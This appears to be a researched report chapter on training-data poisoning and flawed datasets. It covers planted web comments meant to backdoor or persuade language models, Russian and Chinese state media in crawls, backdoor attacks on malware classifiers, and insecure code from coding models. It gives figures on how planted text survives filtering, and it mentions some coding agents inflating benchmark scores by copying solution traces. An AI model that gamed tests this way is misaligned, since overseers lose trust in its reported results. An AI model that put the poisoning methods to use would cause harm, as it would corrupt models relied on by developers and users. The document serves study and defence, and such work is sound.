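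The target of 250 comes from Souly's gibberish experiment, which used much longer documents. Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain only about 3 percent as much planted text as Souly's 250 documents. Graf's smallest model clearly shifted its preferences after training on 260,000 planted tokens. Matching that amount would take about 5,200 surviving comments, or some 130,000 posts. An automated program could still post that many, but it is far more than the 6,300 posts needed for 250 surviving comments.

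The filters did little to distinguish planted comments from real ones. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for similar pages with their original comments. Having a language model revise the planted text over several rounds did not significantly improve its survival, perhaps because the filters score the whole page and the attacker wrote only a small part of it. Removing duplicates did not stop the comments either. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, which keeps the latest of several near-copies, this step might even keep the version of an old page with a newly added comment and discard the earlier ones.

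Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In Graf's test of this practice, 65.3 percent of planted claims favouring a company survived the rewriting, but random characters survived in only 1.2 percent of documents. Planted answers to harmful requests survived in 70 percent of cases, but their trigger survived in only 6.7 percent. Rewriting therefore removes most backdoors of the kinds tested, but much less of the persuasion that looks like ordinary text.

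Graf's team tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common software for pages with comments, with its default settings. Real sites may have spam protection that a saved copy of a page does not reveal, and the crawlers of large AI companies may behave differently from Common Crawl's. The estimate is therefore better evidence of what happens to a posted comment than of how easily an attacker could post thousands.

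Graf's team also examined automated advertising, which lets anyone who pays place content on thousands of websites. This method failed because a simple crawler saves the page without the advertisement. The saved page contains only an empty space and a program that fetches an advertisement when a visitor's browser runs it. Common Crawl does not run such programs, and the team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising spaces in its archive. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. About three-quarters of the spaces now held an advertisement, but in a frame that the browser keeps separate from the page's text. A few spaces contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

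### The Pravda network

The best-documented real case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes the network's growth since April 2022. The French agency Viginum traced the network's administration to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

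Few people read the network's sites. One of the main English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, which led the American Sunlight Project to suggest that the network's content was written for AI systems. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference there that promoting Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The low traffic and Dougan's remark are evidence of a motive, but Dougan was not describing the network's own plans, and the operators of a site with few visitors may also be trying to raise its search ranking.

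The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, it reported 37 archived pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

Even 40,000 pages are only about 0.002 percent of a single monthly crawl. If filtering kept them at the average rate for Olmo 3's web pages, about one in 80, some 500 would remain. The real number could be much higher or lower. It is not directly comparable with the 250 documents in Souly's experiment, because the Pravda pages have no rare trigger and discuss the war in Ukraine, which a great deal of other text on the web also covers. DFRLab expects the pages to have a stronger effect in languages with less text, where there is less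 to contradict them.

DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. Its researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The test could not show whether models learn from the Pravda network, because the model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

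The researchers also ran this test on Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. They conclude that archived pages are not always used for training, since developers such as Meta filter the archive first. The model may instead have been trained on the pages without memorising them.

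Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, failed at an earlier step, when Common Crawl collected its pages. Its sites load articles with a program that runs in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved empty pages, as it did with the advertisements. Press releases on the same sites were ordinary text, and the model could complete one almost exactly.

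Much larger counts of Pravda pages are less reliable. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports nearly two million documents from Pravda-related addresses in Common Crawl for 2024. It also reports a higher rate of them in the high-quality part of a filtered Nvidia dataset than in the low-quality part. But the counts begin in 2013, nine years before the network started, and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Established newspapers in both languages have "Pravda" in their names, so the counts probably include many of their articles. Brandizzi classified only 2.68 percent of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

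The network's claims can also enter training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* reports that hundreds of other webpages cite them. A developer who blocked every Pravda address would still collect these pages, along with the Russian state media that the network copies.

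### Training data or search results

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues repeated the test in April with different prompts and got a much lower figure (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
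| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two teams found links to Pravda at fairly similar rates, and disagreed mainly about how often the chatbots repeated its claims. The prompts partly explain this disagreement. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit misinformation, some with instructions for getting around the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues objected to these choices and noted that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts.

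The researchers attribute the links to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All but a few of the 34 answers with Pravda links responded to very specific prompts about details that only Pravda sites covered, so a search for those details finds little else. Only four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim.

Alyukov's team used a small sample. They put the same 13 prompts to each chatbot eight times, all on one day, and they tested only four of the ten chatbots that NewsGuard had tested, which may not represent the rest. A propaganda network could also deliberately create or look for data voids, although the team think this unlikely because Pravda copies material on every subject.

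More importantly, neither study tested training data. The chatbots could search the web, and an answer that links to a page most likely drew on search results. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit came out. Pretraining and post-training alone took 56 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have learned about the article through training. NewsGuard refers to "retrieved data" in its report, although it also warns about training.

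### State media in pretraining data

The evidence that propaganda has affected models through training is stronger for Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found matching passages in 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

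They then gave several commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from this material. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. This suggests that the companies trained the models on state-coordinated articles or copies of them.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect by continuing to pretrain Llama 2, an older Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on such articles. After 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, though less so, according to the researchers' companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, so some of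 the shift came from further training on Chinese text in general. As in the experiment with Twitter/X posts, the model saw the material in concentrated form after its original pretraining.

Commercial models show the same pattern. In a blind comparison, annotators rated the answer in Chinese to a question about China as more favourable than the answer in English 75.3 percent of the time. State media is one possible cause, but people who write in Chinese may also differ from those who write in English in their opinions and in what they can safely publish.

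Most of this material was written for human readers, so it does not fit the definition of data poisoning. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, said that states sometimes influence language models unintentionally (Princeton SPIA, 2026).

The mix of sources in training data can also change without anyone planting text, because some sites start or stop allowing crawlers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, for state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media made up only 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025, but the share of those pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 percent. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when many independent outlets blocked crawlers and most controlled ones did not.

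The 93 percent figure depends partly on how the researchers classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count Voice of America and other US government broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise was from 33 to 82 percent.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in languages with little other text. They supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, and 58.5 percent of those came from government-controlled outlets, or about one in ten of all Uyghur pages. About one in 21 Belarusian pages came from such outlets.

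### Routes that avoid the web crawl

An attacker could also alter a dataset where its makers store it. Developers download many datasets from public hosts such as Hugging Face, and an intruder or a dishonest contributor who changed one there would not have to get past a crawler. The hashes that Carlini's team recommended might not help, because someone who can replace both the data and the hashes can make them match. Their method assumes that the maintainers are honest and that nobody has tampered with the list of hashes.

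Contractors who write example answers or choose the better of two answers work directly on post-training data. In fine-tuning too, the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, so one contractor could plausibly write enough to create a backdoor, although the company would at least know who wrote them.

Users can influence a model too, if its developer trains it on their conversations or ratings. Microsoft's Tay is an early example.

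Some people spoil training data in protest. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists slightly alter their pictures before posting them, so that a model trained on many such pictures learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of image. The artists do not need to break into anything, but the alteration has to survive any resizing and filtering a developer applies.

### Signs of real attacks

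Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that anyone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched for websites that had changed owners and now served different pictures from the ones on the original list. In the list of 3.3 million images, they found one such site, whose new owner had replaced every picture with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand sites with changed images, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

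DFRLab and Waight's team found propaganda in their later audits, but neither reported a backdoor planted through the public web in a commercial model. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because both teams searched for text they already knew about, whereas an attacker would keep a trigger secret. Most companies also do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for triggers. There is stronger evidence that outsiders can get text into the public crawls from which developers build their datasets, and that those crawls already contain Russian and Chinese state propaganda.

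## Security tools trained on flawed data

Detectors of malicious software and network attacks often perform much worse under realistic conditions than in published tests. Many tests include far too many attacks or let detectors learn from data that would not yet exist in real use. One of the most popular datasets also contained thousands of wrong labels. Attackers can influence what detectors learn, because developers train many detectors on files that anyone can submit.

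### What detectors learn from

A malware classifier sorts programs into harmful and harmless. Its developers collect labelled programs and describe each one by features, such as the system functions it calls or the byte sequences it contains. Training finds the combinations of features that distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones. A network intrusion detector does the same with traffic, usually in the form of flows. Each flow summarizes a single connection between two machines by how long it lasted, how many packets went each way and how large they were.

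Good training data for security tools are hard to get. Companies rarely share real network traffic because it contains private communications, and even public recordings of it lack complete labels for privacy reasons, according to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). Researchers therefore often simulate attacks in a laboratory.

Malware datasets are too large to label by hand, so developers usually copy the verdicts of antivirus products. Many use VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through a large number of antivirus engines. The engines often disagree. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) counted an Android app as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. It left out the apps in between, about 13 percent of the collection it drew on, which probably made its test easier than real use.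 It also cites evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and attackers can change their methods many times in that period.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are also rare, which affects how useful a detector is even if all its labels are correct. Suppose a company's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless events. The table compares a day on this network with a test set in which half of the events are attacks.

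| | One day on the network | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless events | 999,900 | 500 |
| True alarms | 99 | 495 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.98% | 99% |

The detector is right about 99 percent of events in both columns. But in the company's network, an analyst who investigates an alarm will find a real attack less than one time in 100. The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision:

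precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), t is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events it wrongly flags. For half of the alarms to be real at this base rate, f would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent, or one harmless event in 10,000. The balanced test is too small to measure such a rate. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000, ten times too many, it would have about a 60 percent chance of raising no false alarm among 500 harmless events.

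Researchers still use balanced tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on alert triage, which means deciding which alerts from other security tools are real. In a test of 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98 correctly. It made no mistakes on the 50 false alerts, but a model that wrongly passes on 5.8 percent of false alerts would also get 50 in a row right about one time in 20. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks, process tens of thousands of alerts a day and confirm an attack in only a negligible share of cases. With 20,000 false alerts a day, an error rate of 5.8 percent would leave 1,160 for people to investigate.

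A lopsided test can mislead. The same paper also used 35 alerts from a public dataset, only five of them real attacks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 31 of the 35 correctly, but a program that dismissed every alert would have got 30 right.

### Training on the future

Pendlebury and colleagues showed how much the dates of the data matter. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malware, and used them to test two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of malware that a classifier catches:

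F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers commonly split their data at random into training and test sets. Because malware comes in families of closely related programs, a random split gives the training set relatives of most of the test malware, including some that appeared later than the test samples. A classifier in real use has no training examples from a new family. When Pendlebury's team trained malware classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the classifiers' scores fell sharply.

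| Malware in the data | Split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | Training data older than test data | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 90% | Training data older than test data | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The apparent recovery in the last row may be misleading because F1 scores depend on how much of the test set is malware. A program that flagged every app as malware would score 0.95 on a test set that is 90 percent malware and 0.18 on one that is 10 percent malware. MaMaDroid's published F1 score of up to 0.99 came from a test set that was 86 percent malware.

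*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten mistakes in the use of machine learning and found at least three in every paper. In 90 percent of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem, and in 73 percent, the model had learned from information it would not have had in practice.

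In one experiment, researchers combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. DREBIN, an Android malware detector, missed 3.6 percent of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it missed 15.4 percent, although its accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent. The web address of Google Play was one of the features DREBIN relied on most to recognise harmless apps, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart, an example of shortcut learning.

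Newer studies describe similar problems. *LAMDA* (2025) assembled more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, including malware from 1,380 families, and found that standard classifiers still deteriorate over time. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Each paper had at least one of nine common faults, and the papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the faults they contained. Its list of faults differs from Arp's, so comparing the two reviews cannot show whether research practice has improved.

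Evertz and colleagues also measured the effect of one fault, the leakage of test data into training data. Adding 20 percent of the test data to a language model's fine-tuning data raised its F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their pretraining data, so researchers often cannot rule out that a model was trained on a public test set.

### Faults in a standard intrusion dataset

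CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is one of the most popular datasets for testing intrusion detectors, and GPT-5 and Claude have also been tested on alerts from it. It contains five days of simulated traffic, with about 2.8 million flows labelled as harmless or as one of 14 kinds of attack. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen checked the raw traffic and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 percent of it. Many researchers had taken high scores on the dataset as proof that its data were sound.

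One fault came from the program that divided the traffic into flows. A connection normally ends when both sides have sent a closing signal, but the program ended the flow after the first signal. It recorded the few remaining packets as another flow with the same label, and these leftover flows made up a quarter of the dataset. They varied by type of attack because of the tools used to produce the attacks, so a detector could recognise an attack from packets unrelated to its harmful part.

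The labels were also flawed, because the dataset's makers labelled all traffic between an attacking machine and its target during a certain period as an attack, without checking what it contained. Many of these connections had failed or carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet traffic, for example, the machine controlling the infected machines refused two out of three of their attempts to connect.

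Engelen and colleagues corrected the flows, relabeled about 9,100 empty attack flows as harmless, and trained the same kind of detector on the original and corrected data.

| Kind of attack | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
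| Scanning for open ports | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times. Botnet traffic made up only 0.07 percent of the original flows, so a detector that missed all of it would have lost less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

The correction also made the test easier, so the higher scores do not mean that the new detector would catch more real attacks. More worryingly, the old detector recognised botnet traffic largely by the signal that marks a refused connection, so it was better at spotting failed botnet connections than successful ones. Even the new detector relied partly on the absence of that signal.

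Relabelling could not fix every fault. The dataset's creators had simulated one attack with an outdated tool that signalled the server to close each connection, although the attack works by keeping connections open. More than a third of the attack flows in the corrected version still come from this tool.

Later audits found more errors. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, also examined the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and attacks without a correct label. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of dataset labeling, correcting CICIDS2017 changes the ranking of detectors. Researchers who used the original data to choose a detector might therefore have picked a weaker one.

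CICIDS2017 remains one of the most used intrusion-detection datasets, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). The study removed exact copies and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected version of the dataset. Only 7,695 port-scanning flows remained, compared with 159,023 in Engelen's version. When a dataset has that many copies, a random split puts identical flows in both the training and test sets, so a detector can score well by memorizing them. The cleaned data contain only 104 web-attack flows, 32 of them for testing, so one more error changes the measured detection rate for these attacks by about three percentage points.

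Other datasets have had less scrutiny. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) found errors and imprecise official labels in OpTC, a large dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA, and concluded that these flaws make it unclear how well detectors perform. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports finding no public audit of the labels that earlier studies used for E5, another DARPA dataset, and therefore excludes it.

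### Teaching a detector to ignore malware

Malware changes, so developers retrain their classifiers on new samples. Many of these samples come from services such as VirusTotal, which accept files from anyone, including attackers. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes how an attacker could use these services to plant a backdoor in a classifier. The attacker gives some harmless programs an unusual combination of features and submits them. Antivirus engines correctly label them harmless, and a classifier trained on them may learn to treat the combination as a sign of safety. The attacker then builds the same combination into malware. Checking the labels would not expose the backdoor, because they are all correct.

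An attacker can also cause wrong labels. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits a difference between antivirus engines, which often look for specific patterns in a file, and learning classifiers, which judge many features together. Slight changes to a file led antivirus engines to give it the opposite label, while the file still looked almost the same to a classifier. A classifier trained on enough of these altered files also learns the wrong label for the original program. The attack can make malware pass as harmless or make a company's legitimate software look malicious.

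The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and tested eight classifiers, using labels from 13 antivirus engines. On average, the poisoned classifiers misjudged 92 percent of the targets. Each target required planting files equal to 0.06 percent of the training data, or 600 files in a collection of a million. The average F1 score on clean test data fell by no more than 0.15 percentage points, so an ordinary test would probably not reveal the attack. Against the best of six defences, the attack still succeeded 82 percent of the time.

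Yang and colleagues trained the classifiers themselves and assumed that the planted files would reach the training data. They also submitted altered files to the real VirusTotal. Harmless files received enough malicious verdicts to count as malware under common rules, while malware received far fewer than before it was altered. The researchers describe disguising malware as harmless only as a potential risk, and they did not report an attack on a commercial product.

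### Retraining, varied sensors and human review

Security teams usually retrain their detectors, combine several sources of evidence and have people check the results. Each of these practices reduces some of the faults above.

Retraining lets classifiers learn from new kinds of attack, but the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that their performance may be inconsistent over time even with retraining. If a developer retrains at once, the antivirus verdicts used as labels may still change, but waiting a year for them to settle leaves the classifier out of date. Frequent retraining on public submissions also gives attackers more chances to plant files in the training data.

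Combining sensors can help a great deal with false alarms. Suppose the company in the earlier example adds another detector with the same error rates and investigates an event only if both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the numbers for one day are

true alarms: 100 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About half of the alarms are now real, but one more attack goes undetected. The gain depends on the detectors making independent mistakes. Two detectors trained on the same antivirus labels may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would add little. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that combining several kinds of features detected Android malware better than the best single kind, even when years separated the training and test data. But the different kinds of features also agreed less over time.

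Human review works best when the workload is small. At five minutes each, the single detector's 10,098 daily alarms would take about 840 hours to check, or 105 eight-hour shifts. The pair's 198 alarms would take about two shifts. People can also review the training data, and each dataset needs checking only once. Other researchers had relied on test scores for four years before Engelen's team found the faults in CICIDS2017, largely by inspecting the traffic and the program that processed it.

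### Language models in security operations

Some security teams hope that language models can take over part of this review. Available field evidence suggests that analysts have mainly used them for smaller jobs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. They most often used it to understand a computer command (31 percent of queries), followed by writing and editing text (22 percent). Only some of the analysts kept using the model. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so the study is better evidence of how analysts work than of what language models can do today.

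*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 security staff from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for routine work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They said the models had limited technical depth and lacked information about their particular organisation. The public text used to train a model would not include, for example, the fact that a company's backup server normally sends large files at night.

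The staff blamed these limits less on the models than on their own organisations' lack of preparation and people's tendency to trust a model too much. They had usually worried about false alarms, but as they handed over more work, they became more concerned about attacks that a model might mark as harmless and nobody would check. Participants repeatedly brought up data poisoning and prompt injection, which the interviewers had left off their list of risks. Many were still keen to adopt language models and said competitive pressure left them little choice.

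These are opinions, collected between January 2025 and April 2026 while the models were changing quickly, and the study did not measure how many attacks the models missed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes the reliability of language-model agents in the first check of alerts as largely unexplored. In its test, an agent starts from a single alert and searches a working security system for evidence, which is closer to an analyst's job than sorting 100 prepared alerts.

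## Insecure code learned from insecure code

Language models learn to program largely from public code, and they reproduce its common security flaws and outdated methods. In a test designed to expose such flaws, leading models of 2026 wrote programs that worked but were insecure in 13 to 28 percent of attempts. Unsafe training examples are one cause. In a large experiment, removing flawed functions from a model's fine-tuning data nearly halved the number of security flaws in its code.

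### A query built by joining strings

Suppose a website looks up its users by name. A programmer could write the lookup in Python by joining pieces of text:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

If a visitor enters Anna, the database searches for Anna. But a visitor can also enter `' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark closes the name, and the rest becomes part of the command, which now asks for every user whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1. The database returns all of them. This attack is known as SQL injection, after the language of the command. The safe version sends the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the visitor's text as a command:

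```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both versions find Anna, so both pass an ordinary test. Training does not favour the safe one either, because a model learns to match the frequencies in its data. If 60 percent of such lookups in the data join strings, the model will write unsafe lookups about 60 percent of the time, or every time if the tool always picks the most likely version.

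In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic checker on 4.4 million public Python functions and found security flaws in about 1 percent. But most functions never handle a database command, a password or a visitor's input, so the share must be higher among those that do. When a model writes a database lookup, the share among similar functions matters, not the overall figure.

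### How often the code is vulnerable

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) was an early systematic test of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could be unsafe. Copilot's suggestions produced 1,689 complete programs, about 40 percent of which were vulnerable. The researchers did not check whether the programs worked.

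Newer studies test whether the same program both works and is secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 models 119 small tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, without asking for secure code. The researchers tested whether each program worked and then attacked it. Among the newest flagship models from seven developers, the share of single attempts that produced working but insecure code ranged from 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

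Some flaws appeared in almost every model's code. One is log injection, in which a program copies a visitor's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. Removing the line breaks takes one step, but models from every developer left it out. Ordinary public code probably leaves it out too, which would explain why separately trained models share the flaw.

Coding agents work on whole projects instead of single functions. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human developer had first written each feature with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent program called SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0 percent of the features but working and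 secure code for only 11.8 percent.

The test is hard because it includes only features on which the original developers had failed, so the result does not show that agents write less secure code than people do.

### Whether security has kept up with correctness

The answer depends partly on the measure. Santos de Moura and colleagues use the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. This gap is a product:

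gap = (share that works) × (insecure share of working programs)

It can therefore stay the same while working code becomes safer. The table compares Google models on the small tasks and on the whole projects. The whole-project figures are averages over three agent programs.

| Model and test | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, small tasks | 69% | about 38% | about 44% |
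| Gemini 3.1 Pro, small tasks | 94% | about 66% | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole projects | 17% | 6% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, whole projects | 41% | 10% | 75% |

On the small tasks, the gap narrowed only slightly, from about 31 to 28 points, but the newer model's working programs were clearly less likely to be insecure, whereas on whole projects that risk rose. The newer model also solved more tasks, and the additional ones may have been harder to secure, so Zhao and colleagues compared only tasks that all four of their models had solved. On those tasks, 30.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's, though the comparison covers at most a few dozen tasks for each agent program.

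OpenAI's models improved more. Their gap on the small tasks fell from 30 points for GPT-4o to about 10 for GPT-5, then rose to 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that every developer's newest flagship wrote more secure code than its first, but that individual upgrades sometimes made security worse. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble. The test is older than most of the models, so some may have seen its tasks in training, which could exaggerate the improvement.

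The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, which sells security tools, gives an average pass rate of 56 percent for more than 100 models over four years and describes it as unchanged. The best of the 11 new models tested, GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent of the security tasks. An average over all models can stay flat while each developer's best model improves, if enough small or weak models are added to the test.

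Endor Labs, another vendor, extends Zhao's work to newer agents in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor scored 84.9 percent for working code and 24.0 percent for secure code, the highest security score at the time. In June, the company found that some agents' scores were inflated. *Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that these agents had used traces of the solution left in the project files or recalled the fix that the project later published. Scores inflated by recall partly measure what was in the training data. After re-evaluating the results, the company still found that agents scored far lower on security than on working code. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* later ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on both measures.

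### Testing the data explanation

A flaw that is common in both public code and model output suggests a link but does not establish one. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review, lists ten papers that connect vulnerable training examples with insecure output. Some of these papers compare a model's answers to different prompts without changing its training data. To test whether insecure training code causes insecure output, researchers have to change the training data and keep everything else the same.

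Improta and colleagues came close to this. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4.4 million Python functions. They also removed every function that their checker flagged or could not parse, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They had each version write code for the same 551,641 functions.

| | All functions | Flagged functions removed |
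|---|---|---|
| Training functions | 4,413,130 | 4,156,154 |
| Output with any quality problem | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Security problems in the output | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Correct answers on a standard programming test | 51% | 50% |

The first result covers all quality problems, most of which concern maintenance and good practice. Security problems fell by about 45 percent, and the model programmed about as well as before.

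The researchers used the same checker to filter the data and evaluate the output, so the second model may have learned to avoid the flaws this checker detects while still producing those it misses. They inspected 400 of its warnings by hand and confirmed 97.75 percent, but this could reveal only false alarms, not missed flaws. The original model had also learned from two trillion tokens that nobody filtered for this experiment, and some of the remaining flaws may come from that data.

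Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a much smaller version of this experiment with about 110,000 functions. When asked for code to look up a user in a database, the model trained on the unfiltered code built the query by joining strings, while the model trained on filtered code used placeholders, as in the safe example above. The researchers call their evidence weak. The test had only five prompts, and neither model's code ran without corrections.

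Imitating unsafe examples does not explain every flaw. In one task, older models wrote code that searched a text for a plain phrase. Code from the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the phrase as a general search pattern, which lets an attacker submit a pattern and a text that keep the program running for a very long time. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether newer training favours such general solutions. Insecure examples can also affect behaviour outside programming, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

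### Code that was once good advice

Some code was acceptable when it was written but remains in training data after security advice changes. Suppose programmers use a library's old function 10,000 times a year for ten years, then use a safer replacement 10,000 times in the year before a developer collects training data. The old function makes up 100,000 of the 110,000 examples, or 91 percent. A model that matches these frequencies will usually produce the old function, and its training data will contain no examples of replacements released after the collection.

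Websites should store passwords only in a scrambled form that is slow to compute, so that a thief cannot test billions of guesses. Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot often suggested MD5, which is fast to compute and was broken long ago. Importing a suitable modern library at the top of the file improved the suggestions overall, but Copilot's first suggestion was still unsafe.

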